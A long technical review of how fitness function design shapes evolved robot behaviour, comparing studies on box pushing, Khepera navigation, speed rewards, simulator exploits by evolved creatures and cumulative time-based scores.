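Experiments on box pushing show that a designer can also reward stalling by mistake. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper, Kortmann and Postma (2000) evolved simulated Kheperas to push a box down a corridor using four fitness functions, and *Evolutionary robotics* describes the results. Two of the functions depended only on the start and end of the trial, and two added up a value at every time step. In each pair, one function used positions known to an outside observer, and the other used only what the robot could sense.

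The score based on start and end positions was

F = d(B_T, B_0) − ½ d(B_T, R_T)

where d(B_T, B_0) is the distance between the box's final and initial positions and d(B_T, R_T) is the distance between box and robot at the end. The second term penalised robots that left the box before the trial was over. The step-by-step sensor score came from earlier work by Lee and colleagues. It added up an error that evolution tried to make as small as possible:

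e = Σ [α(1 − s) + β(1 − v) + γw]

Here s is the activation of the two front sensors, v is the forward speed of the wheels and w is the difference between the two wheel speeds, all scaled from 0 to 1. The constants α, β and γ are weights. The formula penalises losing contact with the box, driving slowly and curving.

A robot pushing hard against a wall does very well on this formula. The wall activates the front sensors as a box would, so s is close to 1. If the wheels slip, v can also be close to 1, and w is 0 as long as both wheels turn at the same speed. The error is then almost zero although the robot is not moving. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues blamed this for the score's poor results. When they tested the controllers evolved with each score on the other three scores, the score based on start and end positions had produced the best controllers.

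The comparison shows that scoring only the outcome can produce better driving than rewarding signs of good driving at every step. It doesn't show what happens when speed has no effect on the score. Unlike goal-only fitness, the winning score favoured faster robots, because they could push the box further in a trial of fixed length.

*Evolving vision-based navigation on wheeled robots*, by van Leeuwen, Vreeken and Koopman, compared two fitness functions on a real Khepera and found a different result. The robot was meant to drive quickly round a 50 by 60 cm arena without hitting the walls. The simpler function added the speeds of the two wheels at each step, but gave zero if either wheel was turning backwards. The more detailed one gave 50 per cent of its weight to not rotating, 40 per cent to forward wheel motion and 10 per cent to wheel motion of any kind. Neither function included a term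 for collisions.

Under the simpler score, many robots drove straight until they hit a wall. They often started facing away from the wall, so they could score well before crashing. Under the more detailed score, many learned to drive straight and then turn away, though some turned only once they were against the wall. Each version used proximity sensors and produced the same result in two runs.

The more detailed score produced fewer collisions even though it penalised stalls less. A robot whose wheels have stopped scores 0 out of a possible 2 per step on the simpler score, but 0.5 out of 1 on the more detailed one, because it is not rotating. One likely reason for the fewer collisions is that the two scores treat turns differently. A robot that turns on the spot has one wheel going backwards, so it earns nothing during the turn on the simpler score but still gets partial credit on the more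 detailed one. More generally, van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the extra terms made it easier for evolution to reach good solutions.

The surroundings can also partly replace a collision term. According to *Evolutionary robotics*, Jakobi and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding obstacles from a score for fast, straight driving and found it unnecessary in a sufficiently cluttered arena. A robot that hit things there could not keep moving, so it lost points for speed.

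### Adding time, stalls and a planned route to a distance score

*Investigating an A-star Algorithm-based Fitness Function for Mobile Robot Evolution*, by Prabhu, Kyberd and Wetherall, comes closest to comparing a reward for arrival alone with a reward for arrival plus time. They evolved the bodies of simulated robots together with their controllers. Each robot started in the middle of a 4-metre-square arena and had 100 seconds to reach a goal.

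Their basic score depended only on the straight-line distance to the goal at the end of the trial and ran from 0 to 10. Their second score used A-star, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest route across a map, and had five parts:

f = f_a + f_g + f_gt + f_d + f_t

- f_a = (100 − Σd)/10, where Σd is the distance between the robot and an imaginary robot on the A-star route, added up over the trial
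- f_g = 50 if the robot reaches the goal, otherwise 0
- f_gt = (100 − t)/10 if the robot reaches the goal at time t, otherwise 0
- f_d = 5(2a − d_f)/a, where d_f is the final distance to the goal and a is the length of the arena
- f_t = (100 − p)/10, where p is the total time the robot spends standing still

Arriving after 40 seconds instead of 60 adds 2 points. A ten-second stall lowers the score by 2 points if it also delays arrival by ten seconds, because it reduces both the arrival-time term and the standing-still term. Both differences are small compared with the 50 points for arriving. But selection used two-robot tournaments, so even a small advantage could decide which of two successful robots reproduced.

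Prabhu and colleagues ran ten evolutions for each score and goal. Goal C had no obstacles in the way, goal A lay in an arena with obstacles, and goal B was directly behind an obstacle.

| Goal | Runs that arrived, basic score | Runs that arrived, A-star score | Generations to first arrival, basic score | Generations to first arrival, A-star score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 18 to 90 | 20 to 500 |
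| A | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 19 to 90 | 21 to 5,000 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 500 to about 8,000 | none |

For goal C, Prabhu and colleagues report that the A-star score produced smaller and faster robots. This result bears most directly on the effect of including time in a score, but the paper gives no arrival times, so the size of the effect is unknown. The cause is also uncertain, because the A-star score added a planned route, a bonus for arrival, a reward for early arrival and a penalty for standing still all at once. It also gave zero to any robot whose body was too large to get through to the goal.

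Evolution with the A-star score took longer to find a solution in the worst runs and never produced a robot that reached goal B, even after about 37,000 generations. If robots were equally likely to reach B under either score, a split as uneven as five successes to none would occur about 3 per cent of the time. Prabhu and colleagues first suspected that the score gave robots too little incentive to pass the obstacle, but a step-by-step check ruled this out. They suggest instead that robots were evolving to match one ideal route but neither matched it nor reached the goal. Extra terms in a fitness function can therefore make robots less likely to arrive, even when the added requirements look harmless.

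With the basic score, the robots in the five failed runs at goal B drove towards the goal until the obstacle stopped them. They stayed there, close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of the obstacle. Robot C got stuck in the same way in the invented example. In the five successful runs, the robots got round the obstacle by routes that were far from the best available.

The evolved robots didn't use their obstacle sensors effectively. They changed direction only when they hit something or when the controller replayed a fixed pattern of movement. Neither score had a term for collisions, so a robot that bounced off an obstacle in the right direction lost only the time the bounce took. When Prabhu and colleagues did not limit the number of body parts, some evolved robots were so long that they could reach the goal with hardly any movement. The researchers then set a limit of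 15 parts.

They call their results inconclusive, yet also conclude that a score based only on distance or the goal is not enough to evolve fitter robots. Their success rates don't support that claim, since the basic score matched or beat the A-star score at every goal. The claim could still be true of route quality, but they show only example routes and no measurements across runs.

### A real vehicle with a stopwatch

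Doitsidis, Tsourveloudis and Piperidis (2009) measured time separately from the score in *Evolution of Fuzzy Controllers for Robotic Vehicles*. They evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in a 3.7 by 4.5 metre arena, running 80 generations of 30-second trials on the real machine. *An Empirical Study for Fitness Function Selection in Fuzzy Logic Controllers* (Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis, 2006) reports the same measurements and adds the robot's turn rate.

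One fitness function depended only on how much closer the robot was to the target at the end of the trial. Another added a reward for keeping clear of obstacles. The third did not depend on the target and multiplied mean wheel speed by clearance from obstacles. In the classification from the first section, these are aggregate, tailored and behavioural functions, respectively.

The best controller evolved with each score then had one minute to get as close as possible to a target in each of four tests. The table gives results for three of them. Multiplying mean speed by time gives a rough path length, assuming the mean speed was measured over that same time.

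| Test | Measurement | Distance only | Distance and clearance | Speed and clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closest approach | 64 mm | 48 mm | 65 mm |
| 1 | Time to closest approach | 27.9 s | 27.7 s | 30.5 s |
| 1 | Estimated path length | 2.6 m | 2.6 m | 2.7 m |
| 2 | Closest approach | 42 mm | 43 mm | 59 mm |
| 2 | Time to closest approach | 42.8 s | 42.1 s | 30.6 s |
| 2 | Estimated path length | 3.9 m | 3.9 m | 2.8 m |
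| 4 | Closest approach | 125 mm | 122 mm | 111 mm |
| 4 | Time to closest approach | 41.1 s | 44.6 s | 40.3 s |
| 4 | Estimated path length | 3.4 m | 3.6 m | 3.3 m |

Both papers print identical measurements for tests 2 and 3. The efficiency figures calculated from these measurements match those given for test 2 but not those for test 3, so the measurements printed for test 3 are probably a copying error.

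In test 2, the two controllers evolved for closeness took about 12 seconds longer and travelled about 40 per cent further than the one evolved for speed. This looks like the pattern expected from ties, but the recorded time is for the closest approach, which may come well after the robot first gets near the target. For example, a robot could arrive at 59 mm after 30 seconds, circle round and reach 42 mm at 42 seconds. In tests 1 and 4, the estimated path lengths are within about 10 per cent of each other, and in test 1 the controller evolved for speed was the slowest.

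Doitsidis and colleagues compared each controller's closest distance, time, obstacle clearance and mean speed with the best result in the group, then combined the four ratios into an efficiency figure with a maximum of 4. Average efficiency over the four tests was 3.79 for the controller evolved for distance and clearance, 3.79 for distance only, and 3.68 for speed and clearance. The last average appears to contain an error. For test 4, the 2009 paper gives that controller an efficiency of 3.771, while Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis give 3.981. Recalculating from the measurements also gives 3.981, which makes this controller the best in test 4 and raises its average to 3.74. With such small differences and only one controller per score, the ranking is weak evidence that any of the three scores is better for navigation.

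The controllers also had less freedom to differ than in the other experiments. They used fuzzy logic, in which rules such as "if the target is to the left and the way is clear, turn left" act on categories with blurred boundaries. A human expert wrote the rules, and evolution only adjusted the boundaries. One input was the error in the robot's heading, so even the controller evolved without any reward for the target had rules that used the target's direction. This explains how the robot could reach the target anyway.

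Robots often got stuck against obstacles during evolution, so Doitsidis and colleagues added a penalty to all three scores whenever the sensors showed that a robot had been too close to an obstacle for most of the trial. Even the distance-only score therefore penalised the most serious stalls, so the experiment also could not show whether stalls persist without a penalty.

### Arrival alone against arrival plus time

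Hamann and Divband Soorati (2015) compare the widest range of fitness functions in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*. They took four classes of fitness function from the survey by Nelson and colleagues, each requiring a different amount of prior knowledge, and used them to evolve simulated robots for tasks that included obstacle avoidance and finding the way to a goal, once or repeatedly. They used NEAT, which evolves the structure of a neural network as well as its connection weights. They found that greater prior knowledge could make it easier to evolve robots for a task, and they warn against comparing studies without regard to the class of fitness function.

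This fits the labyrinth study only in part. Its sensor-state score used the most detailed assumptions about good driving but produced the fewest successes, because one assumption was that the robot should stay in the middle of the corridor. Prior knowledge helps when it is right about the task, but the A-star route in the experiment by Prabhu and colleagues suggests that even a correct route can be unhelpful if the robots can't follow it.

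The separate measurements in these experiments were mostly about success or the progress of evolution.

| Experiment | Measured apart from the score used in evolution |
|---|---|
| Wales and colleagues | Whether the robot completed the path; type of failure, by observation |
| Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues | Performance on the other three scores |
| van Leeuwen and colleagues | Type of behaviour, by observation |
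| Prabhu and colleagues | Whether the robot arrived; generations needed |
| Doitsidis and colleagues | Closest approach and the time it took; clearance; speed |
| Hamann and Divband Soorati | Potential for adaptation; rate of convergence; performance on the other scores |

The convergence rate in the last row measures how quickly evolution settles on a solution, and a population can converge quickly on a slow robot.

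None of these experiments compares rewarding arrival alone with rewarding arrival plus speed while keeping everything else the same, and no other published experiment is known to do so. Such a comparison would be simple to run in a simulator, using two sets of populations with the same robot, arena, selection method and trial length, and a time bonus in the score of only one set. The experimenter would record each controller's arrival time, path length and seconds of wall contact, and would continue well after nearly all the robots had begun to arrive, because that is when controllers scored only on arrival begin to tie.

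Such an experiment would need more than four evolutions per score. Suppose the average arrival time of the final population varies between evolutions with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. The experimenter would then need about 40 evolutions per score to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-second difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Four evolutions per score would give the same chance only if the difference were roughly 16 seconds or more.

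## Rewarding fast movement for its own sake

Unlike a time bonus, a speed term pays for fast movement wherever the robot is heading. The best-known example comes from the obstacle-avoidance experiment with the Khepera in Lausanne, whose score Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, set out in full. At each time step the robot earned

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

and its fitness was the average of Φ over the trial. All three quantities run from 0 to 1:

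- V is the average speed at which the two wheels turn, in either direction, as a fraction of the maximum.
- Δv is the difference between the speeds of the two wheels, with backward rotation counting as negative. It is 0 when both wheels turn equally fast in the same direction and 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions.
- i is the strongest reading among the eight proximity sensors. It is near 0 when nothing is close and rises towards 1 as the robot nears an obstacle.

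The first factor rewards speed, the second straight driving and the third distance from obstacles. The formula doesn't reward reaching any particular place, so a robot scores as much by driving back the way it came as by driving on.

Because the robot had to measure its own score, V measures how fast the wheels turn, which is not always how fast the robot moves.

The square root makes the formula penalise small deviations from a straight line heavily. If one wheel runs at full speed and the other at 80 per cent, Δv is 0.1. The straightness factor is then 1 − √0.1, or 0.68, whereas 1 − Δv would give 0.90. The robot therefore loses about a third of its score while it follows a gentle curve.

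### Removing the factors one at a time

The table uses four invented behaviours to show what each factor contributes. The driver moves straight down a corridor at 60 per cent of full speed, with its strongest sensor reading at 0.3. The spinner turns on the spot at full speed, far from any wall. The pusher presses head-on against a wall with its wheels slipping at full speed. The idler stands still in the open.

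| Behaviour | V alone | V(1 − √Δv) | V(1 − i) | (1 − √Δv)(1 − i) | All three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Spinner | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Pusher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

With speed alone, the spinner and the pusher tie for first place. Adding straightness eliminates the spinner, so the pusher wins, while adding clearance instead eliminates the pusher, so the spinner wins. Without the speed factor, the idler wins. The driver comes first only when the formula includes all three factors.

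When van Leeuwen and colleagues scored a real Khepera robot on the sum of its wheel speeds, many of their robots drove straight into a wall. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada removed the straightness factor from the fitness function for an experiment with a simulated battery. They noted that a robot could then score reasonably well by spinning in a spot far from the walls.

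Multiplying the factors matters as much as choosing them, because a zero on any factor makes the whole score zero. If the score were the plain average of V, 1 − √Δv and 1 − i, the spinner, the pusher and the idler would each get 0.67, close behind the driver's 0.77.

Floreano and Mondada write that designing the fitness function took some effort and several trials, even for such a simple task, because a designer cannot list in advance everything the robot should do.

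### Evolution in a looping corridor

The robot drove around a closed loop of corridor inside a box of about 80 by 50 cm. The corridor was 8 to 12 cm wide and the robot 5.5 cm across, so some of its sensors were slightly active most of the time, which kept its score below 1.

Each controller was a neural network that linked the eight sensors directly to the two wheels. The two output units also received their own previous activity, which gave the network a short memory. The population had 80 controllers, and each drove for 80 steps of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. Including the random movement between trials, one generation took about 39 minutes, so 100 generations took roughly 65 hours.

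In the first generations, most robots spent their trials rotating in place. The best drove straight at about 2 mm per second, and whether they hit a wall depended largely on where they started. Because fitness is a product of factors, a robot that creeps straight ahead and earns a little on every factor outscores a fast spinner, which earns nothing.

By about generation 50, the best robots drove smoothly, never touched the walls and completed laps of the corridor without turning back. Over the next 50 generations, only their speed kept increasing. Floreano and Mondada replicated the result in many runs. They also tested some of the best controllers among unfamiliar objects, under different lighting and on other Kheperas, and the robots still avoided every obstacle.

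The score did not directly reward laps. In 24 seconds, even the fastest evolved robots could cover only about 1.15 metres, probably less than one lap. But turning round in a narrow loop means slowing down, curving sharply and coming close to a wall, all of which lower the score, so driving on scored better regardless of where it led. Under a similar score in the labyrinths of Wales and colleagues, robots often turned back.

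This score penalised stalling because a robot scores nothing while its wheels are still. For comparison, Floreano and Mondada programmed a Khepera as a Braitenberg vehicle, a hand-made design in which each sensor directly speeds up or slows down the wheels. It avoided obstacles well but stopped when two matching sensors on its left and right were equally active, because the commands to both wheels then fell towards zero. The best evolved robots never got stuck this way. Their output units carried over some of their previous activity, so the same sensor readings did not always produce the same wheel speeds.

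### Why the robots did not drive at full speed

The Khepera could travel at up to 80 mm per second, but the best evolved robots peaked at 48, or 60 per cent of the maximum, even in stretches free of obstacles. Continuing evolution to generation 200 did not make them any faster. Later accounts by the same researchers put the peak at about three quarters of the maximum, in the paper on homing, and about half, in the review by Floreano and Keller.

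The explanation is that the robot could sense and react only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed it would travel 24 mm between sensor readings. The sensors detected a wall at 4 to 5 cm, so a robot driving straight at one would get only about two readings before hitting it. At 48 mm per second it travelled 14 mm between readings and got about three. In the narrowest passages the robot had only 25 mm of free space in total, little more than it would cover between readings at full speed.

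Floreano and Keller report a direct test of this explanation. When the researchers artificially raised the robots' speed, the robots began to collide frequently because they no longer detected walls early enough.

Those collisions must have reduced fitness substantially. Going from 48 to 80 mm per second raises V from 0.6 to 1, so a robot that moved just as straight and stayed as clear of the walls would score two thirds higher. A robot pressed against a wall scores close to zero. If wall contact were the only drawback of speed, a full-speed robot would have to spend more than 40 per cent of its trial against walls before it scored lower than the slower robot. Near misses and sharper corrections would lower that figure by reducing the other two factors.

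The speed term therefore set no limit by itself, and the narrow corridor, the slow sensors and the clearance factor together kept the robot from going faster. The battery experiment is consistent with this explanation. Its best robot drove at nearly full speed most of the time in an open arena of 40 by 45 cm, although it updated its wheel commands even less often. The two experiments also differed in their networks and scores, so the comparison is only suggestive.

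### When speed is the task

Speed is at best a means for a wheeled robot that has to reach a destination, but researchers often make it the task itself for a walking robot, so rewarding speed alone might seem safe there. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2020) tested this on five simulated bodies. Three of them, the Hopper, the Walker2D and the Ant, also appeared in the trial-length experiments of Rosa and colleagues. The other two were the two-legged Halfcheetah and a Humanoid with 17 motorised joints.

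The experiments used OpenAI-ES, an algorithm that scores many slightly altered copies of one neural network and then shifts the network towards the better copies. Each condition had ten runs of 50 million simulation steps each.

They began with the scores that came with the simulator, which, like the score of Rosa and colleagues, rewarded forward progress, added a bonus for staying upright and subtracted several penalties. Here too the bonus led to stalling. In most runs the robots evolved a posture in which they could stand still, and the Humanoid moved on the spot to delay falling.

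Pagliuca and colleagues then removed every term from the fitness function except speed towards the target. Unlike the Khepera's V, this speed depends on where the body goes, so a robot cannot raise it by spinning. They added further terms only where the robots still moved badly.

| Robot | What went wrong | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Nothing | Nothing |
| Walker2D | Nothing | Nothing |
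| Halfcheetah | In some runs, the robot did not use all its joints properly | A charge of 0.1 for each joint at its limit |
| Ant | In some runs, with the joint charge in place, the robot slid forward and fell, or stayed still | A bonus of 0.01 per step upright and a charge for motor effort weighted at 0.01 |
| Humanoid | With all these terms in place, the robot launched itself in unrealistic jumps and fell | A charge for pushing joints past their limits, a larger upright bonus of 0.75 and a charge for facing away from the target |

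When rewarded only for speed, the first three robots walked or hopped well, although the Halfcheetah did poorly in some runs. Adding the small joint penalty made it walk well in every run. Pagliuca and colleagues point out that none of these three robots can bend sideways, so they have fewer ways to lose their balance or drift off course. The Ant and the Humanoid can fall or turn in any direction, and both did poorly when rewarded only for speed.

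The Humanoid's jumps depended on a quirk of the simulator. When a joint goes past its limit, the simulator applies a force to push it back. The evolved robots pressed their joints past the limits for several steps and then reversed their motors, so that the motors' force added to the simulator's. This gave them a burst of speed towards the target, which raised their speed-based score even though they then fell.

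The size of a term mattered as much as its presence. In the original score, an Ant could earn up to 1,000 points over a full trial just by staying upright. In the revised score it could earn at most 10, which was too little to make standing still worthwhile. Pagliuca and colleagues introduced the Ant's bonus and effort penalty at the same time, so the results do not show whether the Ant needed both.

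The same scores had nearly the opposite effect on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that improves a single controller by trying random variations in its actions. PPO trained robots to walk well with the original scores, but it did poorly with the pared-down ones on every body except the Humanoid. Pagliuca and colleagues suggest that the randomness explains the difference. A robot whose actions constantly vary falls over easily, so it has to learn to stay up before it can make progress, and it cannot settle into a motionless pose. An evolved controller acts almost without randomness, so it can learn to walk directly, or learn to stand still if that is rewarded. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately.

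### Staying safe on a slope

If fitness is simply speed, a robot that stands still scores better than one that slides backwards, because sliding backwards counts as negative speed. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020), in *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots*, evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated robots built from up to 15 modules. Each robot spent 50 seconds on flat ground and 50 seconds trying to climb a floor tilted by 5 degrees. The basic measure, s, was the robot's net progress in the required direction divided by the time, in centimetres per second.

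In preliminary tests on the slope, evolution settled on two ways of avoiding a bad score. Some robots merely tried not to slide far from where they started, which Miras and colleagues call a "safe strategy". Others had no joints and could not move at all. The researchers therefore changed the score to

- f = s, if s is above zero
- f = s/10, if s is below zero
- f = −0.1, if s is exactly zero

The last line penalises robots without joints. Miras and colleagues intended the middle line to make the safe strategy less advantageous by comparison, although it looks like a reward for sliding downhill because it shrinks the loss. A robot that tries to climb and tumbles back at 2 cm per second now scores −0.2 instead of −2.

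Whether dividing negative speeds by ten works depends on the method of selection. If controllers are copied in proportion to their scores, the division brings the failed climber closer to the cautious robot. In the final experiments, however, selection depended only on rankings. A robot's overall fitness was the number of others that it matched or beat on both surfaces and beat on at least one, and pairs of robots then competed on that number. The division does not change the order of the negative speeds, so a robot that slid slowly still ranked above one that tumbled.

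The division did change the rank of a motionless robot. With a fixed score of −0.1 and no division, it would rank below a sliding robot only if that robot slid at less than 0.1 cm per second. With the division, it ranks below every robot sliding at less than 1 cm per second. In these experiments, the two changes mainly put pressure on robots to move at all. Miras and colleagues did not report a comparison with the unmodified score, so the size of the effect is unknown.

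### Bodies that scored as fast by falling over

When evolution can also change the body, a robot has more ways to gain speed without walking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such results. The best known comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a neural network to drive their joints.

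Sims scored his first land creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

A rough calculation shows why height raised the score. If a uniform, rigid tower topples without slipping, its centre moves sideways by half the tower's height. Over ten seconds, a 2-metre tower averages 0.1 metres per second and a 10-metre tower 0.5. A creature could double its score by doubling its height, without joints, timing or balance. Walking requires all three to work together before it earns any score.

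Sims stopped the falling by delaying the measurement. Each simulation now began with a period in which the creature's body could settle and use up the energy of its starting posture. Only later movement counted, so a tall creature gained nothing by falling over.

A new fitness measure can bring a new problem, as Peter Krcah found when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the evolved creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall, motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Judged by the scores alone, some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before, which looked like a breakthrough. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on top of a long pole.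 They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

### The cheapest way to raise a speed score

A speed score rewards whatever most easily raises the measured quantity. For the Khepera, that quantity was wheel rotation, so spinning would have been an easy way to score well without the straightness factor. For Sims's creatures, it was movement over the ground, which they could achieve easily by falling. Lehman and colleagues relate such results to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people start optimising for it.

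Exploiting errors in a simulator can be the easiest way to gain speed. Sims's swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. His simulator calculated motion in small steps, using a simple method that was accurate enough at ordinary speeds. During fast movement, however, its errors built up and pushed the creatures through the water unrealistically fast.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar experience with soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them back up, which gave the robots free energy to vibrate across the floor. The researchers kept the speed score and corrected the simulator by increasing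 damping at the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing the rule for the time step.

A designer can also penalise the unwanted movement, or treat energy use as a second objective. *Emergent Morphology* describes simulated walking figures that were rewarded for locomotion, with adjustable terms for the head. The figures gained points for holding the head high and lost points for moving it or hitting the ground with it. Every population got better at moving, but often through unwanted use of the head. In some populations the figures swung it wildly to shift their weight, and in others they used it as a foot. The paper reports that the right weighting of the reward terms was difficult to find because it depended on how freely the body's joints could move, the length of the trial and the physics of the simulation.

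These cases show that such results are possible, but they are poor evidence of how often they occur. Lehman and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions to a call for surprising results, which gave no one a reason to submit runs in which a speed score produced ordinary walking. Rewarding speed alone can also work well, as it did for three bodies in the experiments of Pagliuca and colleagues.

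An odd way of moving can also be useful. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for the fastest gait of a simulated six-legged robot for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. They expected no solution for the case in which no foot ever touched the ground, but the search found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. It had time to turn over because their measurements ignored the first few tenths of a second. Sims had used a similar delay to rule out an unwanted movement. Cully and colleagues had good reason to keep the elbow gait, since they wanted gaits for robots with broken legs.

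An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici helps explain why some behaviours evolve more easily than others. They evolved real two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light and wanted to see whether the classic Braitenberg solution, a nearly straight approach with small corrections, would appear. Many of the robots instead spun towards the light in loops, which looks wasteful. Random mutation was far more likely to find spinning because a very large share of the possible connection weights produced it, while the straight approach needed a delicate balance between the two wheels that only a tiny share of the weights gave.

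In this case the simple solution was also a good one. The spinning robots got stuck in corners less often and coped better with small differences in hardware. Spinning also still worked at high motor speeds, where the classic design could not correct its course quickly enough.

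## Scores that add up over the whole trial

A designer can reward a robot for being quick without measuring its speed, by adding up the points it earns at every step. If it earns one point for each step it spends at the goal, each step of delay in getting there lowers its total by one point.

How strongly this favours quicker robots depends on the length of the trial. In a trial of 100 steps, a robot that arrives at step 20 scores 80 and one that arrives at step 40 scores 60. If robots are copied in proportion to their fitness, the quicker robot leaves a third more copies. In a trial of 1,000 steps, the scores are 980 and 960, and the quicker robot leaves 2 per cent more. Tournament selection would favour the quicker robot in both cases, unless luck in the trials hides the difference.

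### Points only at the goal

Floreano and Urzelai used this kind of score for a Khepera robot that had to turn on a lamp using a switch at one end of an arena, then wait under the lamp at the other end. A robot that found the switch but never reached the lamp scored zero. Even a perfect robot could not score 1, because driving took time.

Two kinds of neural network were evolved for the task. In one, the chromosome fixed the connection weights for the whole trial. In the other, the chromosome held only the rules for changing the weights, which started at random values and changed as the robot drove. A robot that took longer to adapt had less time left to earn points, so the score favoured fast adaptation as well as fast driving.

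The best adaptive robots scored about 0.6 on average over ten evolutions, and the best robots with fixed weights about 0.5. Floreano and Urzelai also tested one of the best robots of each kind ten times. The adaptive one averaged 0.50, or 25 seconds of a 50-second trial under the lit lamp, and the fixed-weight one averaged 0.30, or 15 seconds. The adaptive robot drove fairly straight to the switch and then to the lamp, while the fixed-weight robot kept following the same looping path round the arena, with some attraction to the switch and the lamp.

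Those loops lowered the robot's score, so they did not persist by tying with more direct routes, as detours can under goal-only fitness. Floreano and Urzelai explain that the looping path relied on the arena's unchanging layout and gave the robot a chance of completing the task, though with a lower score. A detour can persist under a time-sensitive score if evolution has found nothing better for that kind of controller.

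Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, scored pairs of simulated e-pucks only on the share of each 60-second episode that they spent over a patch of food. The patch was 20 cm across in an arena 1 metre square, and a robot could detect it only by driving over it. Each robot could send its partner a one-bit signal. In one condition, the controllers also received the direction and nearness of the food.

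With the compass, both robots drove almost straight to the food in every test episode and scored 0.93, although the scoring rule had no term for speed or directness. That score leaves about 4 seconds for the journey, in which a robot at top speed covers roughly half a metre, so they could hardly have been faster. Without the compass, three evolutions produced scores between 0.57 and 0.60. Both conditions used the same scoring rule, so the gap shows the value of knowing where the food is, though the compass condition had only one evolution.

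Robots that behave very differently can have the same average share of time. A robot that always takes about 25 seconds to find the food could score 0.59, and so could one that finds it in 4 seconds in 63 per cent of episodes and never reaches it in the rest.

The three evolutions without a compass reached similar scores by different methods. In one, the robots signalled when they were on the food. In another, they signalled almost constantly while off it, which helped the partner steer towards the sender. In the third, they didn't signal at all. Montes-Gonzalez then evolved three more pairs in a larger arena, 1.5 metres square, with 90-second episodes. The same three methods appeared, but this time the pair that signalled on the food scored 0.55, the silent pair 0.39 and the pair that signalled off it 0.23. The scores differed more because a poor method wasted more time when there was more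 ground to search.

Montes-Gonzalez also gave some robots built-in reflexes for exploring and for avoiding obstacles. Their scores fell to between 0.26 and 0.37, apparently because the reflexes kept interrupting the evolved network's search. When evolution could adjust the priority of each reflex, it weakened obstacle avoidance in all three runs. Touching a wall or the other robot lowered the score only by taking up time, so a reflex that prevented contact helped only if it saved more time than it used. The study did not count collisions, so it does not show whether the robots hit things more often.

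### Points for being close

A cumulative score can avoid the bootstrap problem by also rewarding nearness to the goal at every step. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) at the University of Sussex used such a score for a simulated robot that had to reach the centre of a circular arena and stay there. The robot had touch sensors and two simple light sensors, and the arena had black walls with a white floor and ceiling.

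At each of 100 steps, the robot scored more the closer it was to the centre, and nothing when it was near the wall. A robot that stayed at the exact centre for the whole trial would have scored 100. Because the robots started at least two thirds of the way out, Cliff and colleagues put the practical maximum at 75 to 85. Even a fast robot therefore lost 15 to 25 points while travelling to the centre, and a slower one lost more.

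Eight populations were evolved for 100 generations under each score. Typically, three to five of the eight improved only moderately on their initial random controllers, and the rest came close to the maximum score. One of the best robots drove to the centre and then spun in place for the rest of the trial. Spinning did not lower its score, which depended only on position. In a separate study, *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey examined two networks from different populations that had evolved under the same score. Both networks produced similar, near-optimal behaviour.

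Each controller was tested eight times, and its fitness was the lowest of the eight scores. This rule puts reliability ahead of speed. Suppose one robot scores 60 in every test, while another scores 80 in seven tests and 0 in the eighth. The second has the higher average, 70, but its fitness is 0, while the first has a fitness of 60.

The Sussex group then moved to a real robot that hung from an overhead frame and saw through a camera and a mirror. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, placed a white paper target on a dark wall and scored the robot on

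E = Σ (−dᵢ)

where dᵢ is its distance from the centre of the target at the ith of 20 moments during a 25-second trial. The total is always negative, and it is closest to zero for a robot that reaches the target quickly and stays. Fitness was the worst of four trials from different orientations.

They started from a population that had already evolved to approach a much wider target. Within six generations, a robot evolved that turned until the small target came into view and then drove straight at it. It also succeeded from other starting positions and with smaller and differently shaped targets. It could follow a moving white cylinder, which no robot had encountered during evolution.

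### When waiting nearby earns more

In both Sussex experiments, a robot scored more points the closer it got to the goal, and it kept scoring after it arrived. A score for nearness can go wrong when either condition fails.

Suppose a robot has m steps left and stands at a spot that earns a fraction q of what the goal earns. The goal is k steps away, and the robot earns nothing on the way, perhaps because it has to drive round a wall. If the goal earns one point per step, staying put brings in q·m points and moving on brings in m − k. Moving on is better only if

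m > k/(1 − q)

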